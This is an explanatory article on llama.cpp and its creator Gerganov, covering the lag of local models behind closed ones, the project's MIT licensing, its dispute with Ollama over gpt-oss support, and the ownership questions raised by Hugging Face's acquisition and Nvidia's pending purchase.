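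These figures depend on the date. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day every day after that. Raschka points out that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Other measurements give similar or somewhat larger gaps. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete, and found that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

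The best open-weight models are far too large for a laptop, so none of these gaps is the one a laptop user faces. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At 4.5 bits each, they would take up 619 GB, which would require twenty RTX 5090 cards with 32 GB of memory apiece. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, has 2.78 trillion weights and is a 1.42-terabyte download. That is already about 4 bits per weight, so further quantization could not shrink it to laptop size without ruining it.

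Epoch AI's comparison of models that fit on a single RTX 5090 is closer to Gerganov's situation. Epoch AI found that these models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on a general index in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 scored 52. The data end in August 2025, and Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

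If the same lag held in 2026, the model Gerganov began using around the start of May would have been roughly level with the best closed models of May to November 2025. Those models could already do useful programming work, so his report that the model is a helpful assistant for small jobs is believable. Someone with an ordinary laptop would have to accept a smaller or slower model. But by November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B, a newer model of the same size, on his laptop.

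Small models will probably keep improving. In a conference talk, a speaker named Osman predicted that within about 18 months a graphics card with 32 GB of memory could run a new, more efficient model that matches GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model that would not fit on such a card (AI Engineer, 2026). He called the estimate conservative, but expected local models to remain behind frontier models.

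## What Gerganov has said about openness, ownership and independence

Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in his spare time, but others soon began paying for its development. Two investors funded the company he founded in 2023. Hugging Face took over that company in February 2026, and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September. In response, Gerganov promised that the project would keep to its founding principles.

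### The principles behind ggml

Gerganov founded ggml.ai to support the development of ggml. According to the company's home page, *GGML*, its pre-seed funding came from two technology investors, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Pre-seed funding is the first money a start-up raises, usually in return for a share of the company.

The same page sets out "the ggml way" for contributors, which is to keep the code as small and simple as possible, try crazy ideas and have fun. Having no third-party dependencies also makes the project more independent, because it can't be delayed by an outside library dropping support for a device or changing its licence. But the maintainers have to write and repair code that they could otherwise have imported. However, a program that uses an Nvidia card through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, still needs Nvidia's software.

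The company releases its code under the MIT licence, as Gerganov did with ggwave. People who change or sell the code don't have to publish their changes, pay Gerganov or inform him. The llama.cpp README lists programs that use it, and their developers have chosen very different terms for their own code.

| Program | Licence | What outsiders may do with the program's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4All, Ollama | MIT | Change it and keep the changes private |
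| llamafile | Apache 2.0 | Much the same, with explicit permission to use contributors' patents |
| KoboldCpp | AGPL | Change it, but offer the source to anyone who receives the new version or uses it over a network |
| LM Studio | Proprietary | Nothing without the owner's permission |

If Gerganov had put llama.cpp under the AGPL, a closed-source program such as LM Studio could not easily have included it. The MIT licence he chose brought in more users, but it also lets a company profit from the code without contributing anything.

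ggml.ai calls its approach "open core". The phrase usually describes a business that gives away its main program and sells extras, and the company kept that option by writing that it might later develop extensions "licensed for commercial use". The MIT licence already allows commercial use, so this presumably means extensions that companies would pay for. The sentence remained on the home page after Hugging Face acquired the company.

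Anyone can propose a change on GitHub, where it is reviewed by a maintainer, someone with authority to accept changes. A contributor who commented on the Nvidia deal said that first reviews sometimes came within five minutes and that a change had been accepted that day after two reviews in 42 minutes, while other projects had taken months. Reviews this fast require maintainers who are available for much of the day, which is hard to arrange with volunteers alone. The contributor also praised Gerganov for delegating freely. Another commenter said that the project had only recently begun to accept AI-written code, that it still barred people from using AI to write their descriptions of changes, and that maintainers ignored poor submissions.

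Supporting every vendor's hardware also takes continuous work. ggml has a separate backend, the part that carries out the arithmetic, for each kind of hardware: Metal for Apple's chips, CUDA for Nvidia's, and Vulkan for graphics cards from several makers. When a new model needs an operation that ggml lacks, somebody has to write it for each backend, so a backend can fall behind without anyone deciding to drop it. Until the operation is written, ggml can usually run it on the CPU, but the model slows down.

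### The dispute with Ollama

Ollama, a popular program that downloads and runs local models with one command, illustrates both what the MIT licence allows and the friction it can cause. Its developers first used llama.cpp and later wrote their own software directly on top of ggml. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, many users downloaded them as GGUF files, the format llama.cpp uses, and found that Ollama could not load them.

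Gerganov explained why in a GitHub comment, which a user quoted in *ollama load error*, a discussion opened by kwangtek. Before the release, Ollama's developers had forked ggml, making their own copy and changing it without coordinating with ggml's maintainers. According to Gerganov, the resulting program could not read most gpt-oss GGUF files and was "significantly slower and unoptimized". He added sarcastically that Ollama had at least announced support on release day and appeared in the publicity. He predicted that its developers would soon discard their fork and copy the official code, after users had wasted several days looking for the fault.

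He gave more technical detail on X. OpenAI had stored most of the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, and Gerganov thought Ollama's code for it had too much branching. A GPU works fastest when it carries out the same instruction on many numbers at once, and branching can leave part of it idle while the rest follows a different path.

Ollama answered that it had checked its work against OpenAI's reference implementations, and it pointed to speed tests by someone outside the company. Only the speed tests addressed Gerganov's point, because code can produce correct output and still be slow. He replied that the graph of the results made no sense, because it showed text generation getting faster as the context grew. A longer context should slow it down, because the processor has more to read for every token. He asked whether Ollama was limiting the context to 8,000 tokens, which would have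 reduced the work.

Ollama also had a reason for moving away from llama.cpp, according to a researcher who had talked to its staff at a conference that summer. They said that updating llama.cpp to support a new model could break an older one, and business partners who relied on the older model complained. This account is second-hand, and the researcher could not remember the specific failures. But llama.cpp was changing very quickly, and a company with customers has good reason to want stable software. Other commenters thought Ollama could have kept an older copy of llama.cpp for the older models, since the program took up only a few megabytes.

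Gerganov was right about the technical outcome. Ollama's developers soon replaced their modified code with the official version and thanked ggml's developers. A user in kwangtek's discussion reported that the files worked from version 0.11.5. Gerganov's suggestion that Ollama's developers had put publicity first is harder to verify. They may simply have wanted gpt-oss to work on the day their users would try it, and planned to tidy up the code later.

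In his comment, Gerganov complained about coordination and did not accuse Ollama of breaking the licence, which allowed it to fork ggml without asking. Some of Ollama's critics went further and said the company had distributed its program without the copyright notice the licence requires.

Ollama later switched from building on ggml to supporting Gerganov's llama.cpp directly. PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.30.0-rc17 Shifts to llama.cpp* (2026) quotes the May 2026 release notes that announced the change, and the finished version followed in June. It used llama.cpp to run GGUF models, alongside a separate engine for Apple computers, according to Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026).

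### The move to Hugging Face

On 20 February 2026 Hugging Face, whose website is the main place for sharing open-weight models, announced that Gerganov and his team were joining it. The company already employed two of llama.cpp's core contributors. It gave money as the main reason for the move in *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), promising the project "long-term sustainable resources". The team would keep working full-time on llama.cpp and retain "full autonomy and leadership on the technical directions and the community". The code would remain entirely open source.

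Hugging Face also had a technical reason. It maintains transformers, a Python library in which developers commonly define new models. Someone then has to rewrite each model in C++ before llama.cpp can run it, and small differences between the two versions can introduce errors. Hugging Face wanted to make this step almost automatic. It also planned to make local models easier for casual users to install, because it thought local inference was becoming "a meaningful and competitive alternative to cloud inference".

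Hugging Face wrote in its post that it and Gerganov's team shared the goal of making "open-source superintelligence" accessible to the world. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human. The wording is Hugging Face's, and the post refers to Gerganov in the third person. In his own statement about Nvidia that September, Gerganov wrote of making the technology available to everyone in an accessible and efficient way, and did not use the word "superintelligence".

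Most readers who commented on the announcement were pleased. One sceptic listed Trixbox, PC-BSD and FreeNAS as open-source projects that had suffered after companies took them over. Another predicted that users would eventually need a Hugging Face account to quantize a model with llama.cpp. Willison was more hopeful because he considered Hugging Face a good steward of open-source software.

Hugging Face's management at the time promised autonomy, but a new owner could replace those managers or change the budget. That possibility became more pressing just over six months later.

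### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which had already invested in Hugging Face, announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face had turned Nvidia down in the past, according to Fortune's *hugging face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that this time Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached him.

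In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the Hugging Face platform would stay open to models from every developer. He said users would choose their own software, cloud provider and chips, and would not need Nvidia hardware to build on the platform or deploy through it. He did not mention llama.cpp.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep them. Developers use Hugging Face partly because it works with everyone's hardware, and they might leave if it became mainly a way to sell Nvidia products. An investor made this argument in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). But Nvidia could favour its own products in small ways, such as through default settings or which instructions appear first, without driving many developers away.

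The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, as Stan (2026) reported on 28 October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia previously agreed to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, but abandoned the deal two months after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it in December 2021. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, an analysis by the Italian IT firm noze, warns against taking the comparison between the two deals too far, because Nvidia's competitors use Arm's designs to make their chips, whereas Hugging Face distributes models that run on finished chips.

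The deal had not closed by 4 December 2026. Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Until the deal closes, Hugging Face remains the maintainers' employer. About $11.9 billion of the price would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to a share programme meant to retain employees.

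### Gerganov's response

On X, Gerganov welcomed the deal. He called Nvidia "an active supporter" of llama.cpp and wrote that Nvidia's engineers had contributed code for more than a year, worked with the community and supplied hardware for development and testing. He expected Nvidia's support to make the project's long-term goals easier to achieve.

He also promised that work on all the backends would continue as usual, "driven and shaped by the community", because he considered being hardware-agnostic "one of the most important qualities of the project". He called an independent software platform of this kind "crucial for the rapid adoption of AI locally". He did not discuss the misuse or regulation of open-weight models in the statement, so it gives no basis for inferring his position on either.

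Once the deal closes, Nvidia will own the company that pays llama.cpp's maintainers. This creates a possible conflict of interest, because llama.cpp also helps people use rivals' chips. Gerganov wrote the first version for a MacBook, and someone who can run a good model on an Apple or AMD computer has less reason to buy an Nvidia card. Nvidia would benefit if llama.cpp ran best on Nvidia hardware, even if it still ran on other companies' hardware.

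Nvidia also benefits when llama.cpp does well. Many people who run models at home buy its graphics cards, and a manager responsible for local AI at Nvidia replied to Gerganov that his own team's goal was to grow local AI. Nvidia's engineers have already improved llama.cpp, and Ollama credited them and the llama.cpp team with making its June 2026 release up to 20 percent faster on Nvidia hardware. Such work doesn't make other cards slower, but the speed gap grows unless someone does similar work for them.

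Gerganov's promise is credible because he has led the project since it began and knows what each backend needs. But he made it as an employee of the company Nvidia is buying. As long as he has the autonomy Hugging Face promised him, he can decide how the project treats a contribution from AMD, but he cannot guarantee how many people Nvidia will pay to work on llama.cpp or what it will ask them to do.

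### What a fork could protect

If Nvidia did neglect other companies' chips, anyone could fork llama.cpp. The MIT licence would let them take all the published code, including the backends for Apple, AMD and Intel hardware, and develop it under another name. An owner could put its own future work under stricter terms, but people could keep using and sharing the versions already published. Forks already exist, including ik_llama.cpp, which Gerganov's former boss Kawrakow maintains.

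A fork of llama.cpp would copy the code but not bring its maintainers. Ollama's experience with gpt-oss shows how difficult maintaining the code is, even for a company with paid programmers and a strong interest in the result. Ollama was maintaining code for only that family of models and still went back to the official version. Developers of a full replacement would have to support new models on every backend as they appeared, and persuade contributors to send their changes to the new project instead.

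Testing needs hardware as well as people. A change that works on an Nvidia card can produce wrong output or crash on an AMD one, and often the only way to tell is to run it on both. Nvidia already supplies equipment to the project. Its rivals would have to make sure maintainers could test on their chips too, including each new generation.

The order in which maintainers review changes could matter most, because it would be hard to call unfair. Suppose they have time to review 20 substantial changes a week and receive 30. Nvidia's engineers submit 12 that are well tested and easy to check, and the maintainers accept them all. That leaves time for eight of the other 18. Nobody has broken the promise to accept work on every backend, but most of the other contributors have to wait, and some may give up.

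Nvidia's promises about the platform are easier to check. noze suggests watching whether Hugging Face's software can still download models from a copy of the site hosted elsewhere, whether the interface that other programs use stays the same, and whether developers can still publish instructions for running their models on any company's chips. People who depend on a model can also keep their own copy of its weights, which will work whatever happens to the site.

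The closest equivalent for llama.cpp would be to run the same models on Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple hardware after each release and record how long changes to each backend wait for review. One slow release would prove little, since a new model may suit one kind of chip. If the other backends fell steadily further behind while finished improvements to them waited for review, Gerganov's promise would be failing. AMD, Intel and Apple could reduce that risk by paying their own engineers to maintain and review those backends within the main project, which would cost them much less than supporting a fork.
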